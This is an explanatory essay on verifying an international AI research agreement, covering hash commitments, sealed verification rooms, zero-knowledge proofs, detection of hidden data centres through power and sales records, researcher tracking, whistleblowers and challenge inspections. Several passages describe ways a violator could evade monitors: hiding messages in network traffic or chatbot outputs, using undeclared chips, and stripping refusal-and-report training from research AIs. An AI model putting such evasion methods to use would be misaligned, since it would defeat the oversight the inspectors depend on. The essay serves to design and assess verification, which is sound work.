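Engineers are trying to build checks that reveal very little, and most of their designs use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. A company can therefore give inspectors a hash now and show them the file later, and the inspectors will know that the company has not altered the file in between.

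The most detailed design for rival states comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026. For a company that runs a chatbot, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the cables into the monitored servers compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves. Both sides store the hashes, but only the company stores the data.
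2. The company writes a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
3. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The company sends this data, along with whatever is needed to repeat the job, to a sealed room inside its own data centre. Two computers, one trusted by each side, check that the data matches the hashes.
5. Both computers run the job again and compare the result with the original. They also check that the job was allowed, for instance that it used an approved model.
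6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The data stays inside.

The company has to commit itself before it knows which jobs the inspectors will check. It can also hand over one record without exposing the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers them all. To prove that a record belongs to a set of a million, the company needs to reveal only that record and about twenty hashes.

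A single computer that both sides trusted would be simpler than two. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result, but the UN board warns that it is probably not secure against every government. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Sabotage can be nearly invisible. For example, researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing the chemicals in its silicon, without adding circuits. Cankaya's design requires both sides to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together, which gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors' equipment sends out.

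The inspectors' computer could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, with each failure carrying one bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many failures to tolerate. At ten a year, it would take over 25 years to leak a 256-bit encryption key this way.

The company could also try to cheat by hiding messages in its own traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would remove many of the hiding places, for example by changing the timing of data packets and replacing arbitrary numbers in their headers. The company might instead hide a message in a chatbot's answers and blame any mismatch on random variation between runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) weakens that excuse. It concludes that modern software for running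 AI models would give inspectors exactly the same output every time, provided they know certain settings.

Inspectors who repeat parts of a training run can use the same kind of commitment. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer commits to the final parameters and its records before anyone chooses which parts of the run to repeat.

### What random checks can prove

If a share *p* of the outputs is false and inspectors check *k* outputs at random, their chance of finding at least one false output is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If 0.1% are false and inspectors check 3,000, they have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding none, and so about a 95% chance of catching the company.

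| Share of outputs that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs. If a data centre produced 10 million outputs a day, 3,000 checks would repeat only 0.03% of its work. This is why Cankaya thinks checks can take little computing power. A company can keep its cheating secret only if it escapes every check.

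Cheating is harder to detect when it is spread over time. Suppose the company falsified only 100 of those 10 million outputs each day. The inspectors would have a 3% chance of catching it on any one day and would need 100 days to reach 95%. If the company needed to cheat for only a month, it would have about a 40% chance of escaping detection. The formula also assumes that re-running a false output always exposes it. If this worked only half the time, the 95% in the example would fall to 78%.

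False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one honest output in 10,000 failed because of such faults (an invented rate), 3,000 checks a day would cause about 110 false alarms a year. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He wants the parties to learn the usual causes of errors before relying on the system, and to agree on how to investigate.

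Inspectors cannot learn about undeclared chips by checking more outputs, because every sample comes from the records of monitored cables. A secret cluster in a warehouse has no monitored cables and produces no hashes, so the inspectors could never select its work. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware out of their design.

Declared chips could do secret work too. Devices on the outside cables make it hard to send the results out, but they do not directly stop the work. Someone could also carry the results out on a drive unless guards prevented it. To check the electricity readings, inspectors could repeat the declared jobs on their own computers and measure the power used. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that energy use varies with the chips, their firmware and their cooling. A power meter also cannot show which number format the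 secret work used, and the company could choose the format.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. It lets a company convince anyone that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI models. The company first commits to the model's parameters and the intermediate results with a short fingerprint, so it cannot change them later. It then expresses the calculation as equations.

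Most of these equations are long sums, because AI models mainly multiply large tables of numbers. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends *n* random numbers one at a time, and the company answers each with a short formula that has to fit its earlier answers. A sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. A company that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the company proves that each input and output appear together in a table fixed in advance.

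Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues report taking almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed about 2,000 tokens of text once. One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) took two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though not all at once.

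If the same ratio held for a 35-hour training run on 1,000 H100s, proving the whole run would occupy those chips for four years. Proving a random 0.1% of the steps would be feasible, taking another 35 hours and doubling the total chip time. Full training would probably be harder to prove than these experiments, which changed only a small part of each model. Proofs about inference are getting much faster. Xia and colleagues list a system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to adopt if they become practical.

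Even a fast proof would establish only the exact claim in it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, proves that a company has a valid record of a calculation, but not which chip ran it. A violator with hidden chips could use them for the declared job and use the declared chips for something forbidden. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that need an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Article VIII of the MIRI draft also depends on such a judgement. A company could prove that it ran a particular optimiser, but someone would still have to decide whether the optimiser "significantly" raised capability.

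### Managed access and military sites

Managed access protects secrets without cryptography by letting inspectors visit a site within agreed limits that hide whatever is irrelevant to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspected countries may cover sensitive equipment and log off their computers. This works well when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but at an AI site they need to inspect the computers themselves. The hosts could let them count the chips and trace the cables with the screens off, but the inspectors would need something like Cankaya's sealed room to learn what the chips were doing.

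It is easier to show that a military building has no large cluster than to show what a cluster does. On 8 March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), with the Swiss Armed Forces and others, held a practice inspection to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes the exercise, which took place at a former Swiss air defence site near Menzingen. To check for a large cluster, inspectors could look for heavy power lines and cooling equipment. They could rule out thousands of chips fairly confidently, but sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and would be easy to miss.

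Exempting any large military cluster would be simplest, but it would create an obvious place to hide a secret state project, the violation that other countries would fear most. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, where they could run sensitive work without revealing national security secrets. This might suit a one-off test of a military model, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to plan a war in a building that Chinese guards help to protect.

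Nuclear researchers have developed a check that may be more useful. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes how inspectors can compare a warhead with a trusted example of the same type. A mask of unknown composition scrambles the measurements, so the inspectors learn whether the two match but not how either is designed. An army could use hashes to show that it was running an approved model without revealing its prompts. The comparison would not work for a new training run, because there would be no trusted example to compare it with.

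A military site would have to accept some leakage. Even if the hashes revealed nothing about the data, a sudden rise in their number might show that the army was preparing an operation. The army could send meaningless traffic at quiet times to hide the change, though this would cost money and give the inspectors more to check.

### What engineers have built so far

Engineers were testing parts of these systems in the summer of 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot system for re-running work, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on memory wiping and power analysis. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on servers with H100 chips while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes both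 failures and successes, an arrangement close to what Daley recommends.

Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" in which researchers measured and reduced the information revealed in six narrow verification tasks. This is evidence that engineers can test filterability, but Daley cautions that it does not show that a whole inspection system could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

Estimates of how long such a system would take to build vary widely. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks a verification system for large-scale use may take a few years of intense effort, and doubts that industry alone would make it secure enough for arms control. In 2025 the UN board reported that experts disagreed about building verification into AI hardware. The most optimistic thought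 it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

Chinese participation is still limited. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports that a workshop of about forty people in Berkeley found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Interest has since grown. In August, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) made a Chinese case for verification technology. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing cannot separate safety tests based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, while Chinese promises that nobody can check do little to reassure Washington. Cryptography could help both, because it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without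 revealing a model's parameters or data. Dong acknowledges that governments would still argue over where to draw red lines.

In a joint Chinese and Western paper, Shih and colleagues present proof-based checks as a complement to other methods and discuss how the two countries could develop verification that both trust. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI researchers would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in each country.

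## Looking for undeclared research

Inspectors cannot check the logs or cables of a laboratory they don't know about, so Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. A violator could use them to run experiments and AI systems that plan the next experiments.

*How to Catch a GPU* comes to a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones from the factory and finding undeclared ones. The search for undeclared chips is likely to fail first as algorithms improve, because a violation will take fewer chips and fit in a smaller site. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to search. Inspectors can still check chips whose location they know.

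### What size of site can be found

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so their plan for bringing chips under monitoring starts with the largest sites.

| H100-equivalents at the site | When the MIRI plan expects to have found it | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Transmission lines, very large buildings, news reports |
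| 10,000 | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | Day 100 | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | Year 2 | Almost nothing |

The plan does not match the draft's text. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit of 16, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues allow two years for the smallest of these clusters. A government that followed the plan exactly would be in breach by the fifth month. The drafters could fix this by writing the staged deadlines into Article V.

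The figure of 10,000 depends mainly on cooling. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, which takes equipment that looks odd on a small building. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a program for finding data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

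Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the research group Epoch AI as warning that companies sometimes keep rental deals secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify its tenants.

### Chip sales and electricity

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues propose that each government collect several years of records from chip manufacturers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with owners' declarations. They expect that even a classified government programme bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records.

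The records have large gaps, however. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Checking samples of sales records would not help find these chips, because they drop out of the records at the last legal sale.

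Monitoring electricity use is a more promising way to find small sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asked whether American grid data could reveal a cluster as small as the MIRI limit. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average American homes, so a load like this is very unlikely to come from a house. Some businesses use as much, but most of them close at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had a load as steady as an AI cluster's.

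Utilities have searched for hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and the utility cut theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices on its network. Parshall estimates that each of the growers' sites used 20–40 kilowatts, so the utility was looking for loads about as large as that of sixteen H100s. Such searches can also lead to lawsuits. A civil liberties group sued after Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

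A cluster inside a larger business would not stand out in the data, so inspectors would have to visit likely sites at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use enough power to mask sixteen H100s. If *m* of *N* sites contain a hidden cluster and inspectors visit *n* of them, their chance of missing every cluster is about (1 − *n*/*N*)*ᵐ*. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, a violator would need about 130 such clusters, and inspectors making about 2,650 visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the violator would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a programme this large is possible.

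Detection is much harder at the limits in the MIRI draft. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two clusters, and the same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year. To have a 95% chance of finding a single cluster, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 112,000 a year. A research group may need only one cluster, since Barnett found that half of the innovations he studied took fewer than eight H100s. Random visits are therefore a good way to find a large secret training run, however widely its owner spreads it, but they are unlikely to find research.

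Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the grid data. An American official looking for a rogue company in Ohio probably can, but a Chinese official looking for a secret American project could not, because the US government might have altered the figures. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

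### What intelligence agencies can add

The draft relies mainly on the other parties' intelligence agencies to detect a secret state project. Article X has each party check compliance using its national technical means, which are its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. It also forbids parties to interfere with one another's national technical means or to deliberately hide activities from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The ban on concealment is useful because it makes deliberately hiding a site a violation, regardless of what is inside.

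The technical body would have no spies of its own. One of its divisions would receive intelligence that governments chose to share, and it would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each run a separate verification effort. The draft does not seem to require either country to share intelligence in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other. This is plausible, but France or Brazil would have no easy way to check an accusation, and neither would learn of a violation that both great powers preferred to ignore.

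The best precedent is North Korea. In 1992 the North Korean government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. The agency's inspectors took samples, and the isotopes in them pointed to several operations over a longer period. American satellite images then showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused. But the agency had detected the false declaration within a year of its first inspections by combining its own measurements with a member state's intelligence.

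Inspectors looking for undeclared AI research could use satellites, as nuclear inspectors do, but they would have no evidence comparable to isotopes. Plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can date years later, while a training experiment leaves files, which its owner can delete, and used chips that look like any others. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results. A search of their computers might therefore still uncover records of the work, provided the inspectors knew whose computers to search.

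### Keeping track of the researchers

A research project also needs people, at least for now, and Scher and colleagues tried to estimate how many people the parties would have to watch.

| Group | Rough size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
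| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They then allowed for companies such as Anthropic that do not publish such lists. Interviewing all 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews every working day, rising to 280 for everyone who attends the top conferences. The larger groups are too big to follow individually, so the parties would have to hope that a secret project hired at least a few people from the smaller ones.

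Article IX would let the parties monitor where people who used to do restricted research now work. If thirty of them left their jobs in the same few months and were vague about what they did next, an intelligence agency would have a lead. A drop in publications can also point to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, guessed that the Allies were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Missing papers are a weaker clue in AI because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. The version of Article IX on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts". Following thousands of people who have broken no law, perhaps for decades, would be very hard to defend in a democracy, and tax and employment records would provide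 much of the same information.

American and Chinese officials could also interview these researchers. Baker and colleagues think a group that had agreed on a false story might struggle to tell it convincingly. They would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list to protect unrelated secrets. Under the MIRI draft, the researcher's own government may oversee the interview. Scher and colleagues intend this to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but a Chinese engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret Chinese project with a Chinese official listening. In 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 addressed this problem in Iraq by giving inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families out of the country for the interviews. An AI agreement would need similar rights for its most important interviews, though neither great power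 would accept them easily.

### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. Parties may not retaliate by dismissing, blacklisting, prosecuting, imprisoning or physically harming them. Any secrecy clause that would stop someone from reporting is void. Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and arrange a safe route out.

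The ban on retaliation and the rule on secrecy clauses would probably help most inside private companies, where a court could enforce them. They would help someone in a secret state project much less, because the government that promised not to retaliate would be the one breaking the agreement. That person would need asylum. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle in the United States with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered visas to as many as 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues think the parties might have to amend refugee law so that reporting a violation clearly counts as grounds for asylum.

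The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose reward scheme is Scher's model, had paid 444 people an average of about $5 million each by late 2024, according to figures in the National Law Review. Annual payments vary a good deal, and fell from more than $255 million in the 2024 fiscal year to just over $60 million in 2025, when the SEC rewarded 48 people. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* lists China among the leading foreign sources of tips in 2025. So some people in China will report wrongdoing to an American agency, although exposing a fraud is far less dangerous than exposing a state secret.

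An AI agreement could not copy the scheme exactly, because a government is unlikely to pay a fine that the parties could share with the informant. The parties would need to set up a fund for rewards in advance. The MIRI draft includes no payments to informants, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

### The chance that someone talks

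The more people work on an undeclared project, the more likely an insider is to expose it. If each of *k* insiders has an independent chance *p* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, the same formula as for random checks. When *p* is 1%, the chance of exposure within a year is 87% for a project of 200 people and less than 10% for a project of 10.

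| Insiders | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Building frontier models has taken teams at the larger end of this range. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, excluding the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Even an 87% chance of exposure might not deter a government. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, in which a rational violator cheats if the chance of being caught is lower than *gain* / (*gain* + *penalty*). A government that valued success at nine times the penalty would cheat if that chance were below 90%. If its leaders believed that superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance, they might value success much more highly.

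The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The same security service would vet everyone on the project, they would all fear the same punishment, and most would probably believe in the work. Many might know too little to realise that it was illegal. If half of all secret projects recruited so carefully that nobody would ever talk, and each person in the other half had a 2% chance of talking, the average would still be 1%, but the chance that a project of 200 is exposed would fall from 87% to 49%.

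The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of how hard undeclared research can be to uncover. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons in secret. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected this, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody a right to inspect. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

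By then tens of thousands of people had worked on it. Even if the workforce averaged only 10,000 over those sixteen years, there was one decisive defection in 160,000 person-years, compared with the one in 100 assumed above. The comparison is a little unfair, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and nobody offered them rewards or a safe way to report. Still, a state that controls its borders and press can evidently keep a very large secret for a long time, and 1% is probably much too high for such a state.

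### Too many false alarms

A reporting system that works well also attracts bad reports. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). An AI hotline would also attract people who report obsessively, along with employees with grudges and perhaps foreign agents trying to waste the inspectors' time.

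The problem is worse when investigators screen a large population for a few violators. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a lie-detector test. It assumes a test more accurate than the evidence supports. If the examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees would fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it to avoid failing loyal employees, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

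At the more sensitive setting, testing the 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies would put about 800 innocent people under suspicion. The council advised against relying on polygraphs to screen staff, but thought they might deter some people and prompt others to confess. Later that year a senior official at the US Department of Energy recommended cutting the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). Scher would still fund research into better lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal can justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend that research because governments could abuse the results. Their caution seems right, since a secret police force would find a reliable lie detector at least as useful as an arms inspector would.

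The same arithmetic applies to electricity data, employment records and any other search for something rare. Combining independent signals helps, as with Baker and colleagues' six layers. If the council's 10,000 employees took two independent tests of the same quality, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both, so one in 41 of those who failed would be a spy, instead of one in 200. An unexplained electrical load and an engineer with a vague new job are each weak evidence alone, but if the engineer worked at the building with the load, the parties would have a reasonable case for a short-notice inspection.

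### When AI systems do the research

Most of these methods assume that research needs many skilled people, which may not remain true. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking the number of researchers at frontier companies, because it could fall if a few people with AI help can do most of the work. If a secret project could replace 200 people with 10, its chance of exposure in the calculation above would drop from 87% to under 10%, even if each of the 10 was as likely to talk as before. They would probably be less likely to talk, since a project that small can choose only the most loyal people.

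Employment tracking would lose much of its value too. If AI put thousands of researchers out of work, a few dozen who left the field would no longer look suspicious, and a secret project might not need to hire any of them. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A violator would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Finding secret projects would depend on finding their chips, which is the weakest part of the search.

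Baker and colleagues expect that even a fully automated project would have leaders, people who build and repair its data centres, and perhaps staff who supervise the AI systems. They also suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do research to refuse forbidden work and try to report it. Somebody on a secret project would then have to remove that training, and that person could become a whistleblower. However, this would add only one or two potential whistleblowers, and it would fail against a state that had trained its own model without the safeguard.

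Technicians may be the hardest people for a violator to do without. Parshall estimates that a cluster of sixteen H100s needs about one manual repair a year. A violator with 130 such clusters would need at least one or two busy technicians, and probably also electricians and internet providers. Someone with a single cluster could do the repairs alone.

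## Raising an objection, consulting and inspecting on challenge

Suppose the California company finishes its run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, and Chinese testers find that the new model solves mathematics problems that no other model of its size can. They suspect that the company used a prohibited training method and disguised it in the code it submitted. Chinese intelligence also has a tip that the company's engineers keep visiting an unregistered building in Nevada. The company may have cheated, or just found unusually good training data. Article XI of the MIRI draft sets out how China could ask whether the company cheated.

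### From a notice to an inspection

China first notifies the United States and shares its concern with the Director-General and the Executive Council. Any party may do this about a possible violation or an ambiguous situation, so China does not have to accuse the United States of a violation. The draft does not specify what evidence the notice must contain, so China must decide whether to mention the Nevada building. Mentioning it may let American officials work out who the informant is, but if China mentions only the test scores, they can answer without discussing Nevada.

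The United States then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification, though it is unclear whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They halved the time because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. Their concern is reasonable, because the company's run took about 35 hours and could be repeated before the acknowledgement was due. An illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s, also at 40% of full speed, would take less than three days.

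If China is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Executive Council to help. The Council shares any relevant information it has. It may also have the technical body collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a way to settle the matter. In a closed session, the company's engineers could go through the code with the technical body's experts and explain where the mathematical ability came from.

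China can also request a challenge inspection of the Nevada building. Once the Council calls for one, the United States has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During those hours, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This is useful because someone could remove sixteen H100s in a van.

| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| The United States acknowledges the notice | 36 hours |
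| The United States provides clarification | 5 days |
| The Council takes up the dispute | None |
| The technical body collects documents and holds closed sessions | None |
| The Council decides whether to inspect | None |
| Both sides approve the inspectors | None |
| The United States opens the site | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| The inspectors finish and report | None |
| The Council decides whether there was a violation | None |

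Three of the nine steps have a deadline, and the slowest steps are among those without one. Even the 24-hour rule leaves room for delay, because the requesting and host countries must both approve the inspection team. The United States could grant access on time and still be disputing who may be on the team. The technical body is supposed to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would solve this problem if a team drawn from them needed no further approval.

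The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower to open the site but leaves less room for delay at other stages. Its Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. The host must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The MIRI draft could borrow this approach. If it allowed three days for the technical sessions and 12 hours for the Council's decision, inspectors could be inside the Nevada building nine and a half days after China's notice.

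A state can meet a deadline without giving an honest answer. In October 2021, 45 countries used the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, largely with questions of its own. The MIRI draft sets no standard for an adequate clarification and no penalty for an evasive one, so the United States could respond to a Chinese request in the same way.

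### Should the research stop during the talks?

Article XI does not require anyone to stop the disputed work, but other articles contain powers to stop it. The technical body can pause a training run with worrying results. Under Article IV, a party that discovers an illegal run must halt it until the technical body approves its resumption. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot be confident that a group of declared chips is doing only permitted work, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. An objection does not automatically trigger any of these powers, and the United States could apparently veto the technical body's decision to use them.

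The best reason for an automatic pause is that nobody can undo research. Engineers will still know what they learned even if inspectors remove their chips. Going by Barnett's study, a laboratory with eight H100s could finish the experiments for a typical innovation in about three days, before its government had finished drafting the clarification. A pause would also give the laboratory a reason to want a quick answer from its government, rather than a reason to prolong the talks.

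However, a rival could use objections to stop whatever work it found most threatening. China could object to each promising American project in turn, and American officials would surely retaliate. The direct cost would be modest at first. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million, so if they last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $300,000. A company with 100,000 of them would lose about $30 million, and the lost time might matter more than the money.

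How much ground a laboratory would lose when an objection pauses its work would depend on the kind of agreement. Under a halt, it loses little because its competitors are also barred from advancing the frontier. If the agreement only slows research, competitors keep moving, and a few well-timed objections could decide who leads. Automatic pauses therefore make more sense in the MIRI draft than in a plan like the AI Futures Project's.

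A less disruptive first step would be to preserve the evidence. From the moment of the notice, the laboratory would have to keep all its code, logs and saved models, and leave its hardware in place. It could carry on with its other work and keep serving customers. The agreement could also pause work on the disputed method alone for perhaps ten days, after which the pause would end unless the technical body's experts found the suspicion reasonable. The drafters could discourage frivolous objections by copying another rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country that abuses its right to request an inspection may have to pay for it.

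### Who can block an inspection

The procedure's weakest point is that a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States could block one in Nevada and China could block one in Shenzhen. Either country could apparently also stop the technical body from collecting documents or holding the closed sessions.

Other countries would be worse off. If France suspected an American laboratory, it would need both the United States and China to approve an inspection. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement, because without a credible threat of detection each side may fear that the other is cheating. But their voting rule removes that threat for the United States and China, where it matters most, by letting each veto inspections of itself.

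China could still learn something from a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials initially see a 10% chance that the Nevada building holds a secret laboratory. They expect the American government to refuse an inspection 90% of the time if it is hiding something illegal, and 30% of the time if it is only protecting ordinary secrets. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance of a secret laboratory to 25%, which is far from proof. If better protection for secrets cut the rate of innocent refusals to 5%, a refusal would raise the chance to 67%. The sealed rooms and hashes that engineers are developing to protect secrets would therefore make it harder to refuse an inspection without looking guilty.

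Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is the reverse of theirs. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting country nor the country to be inspected takes part in the decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has a rule between these two and requires 30 of its council's 51 members to vote in favour.

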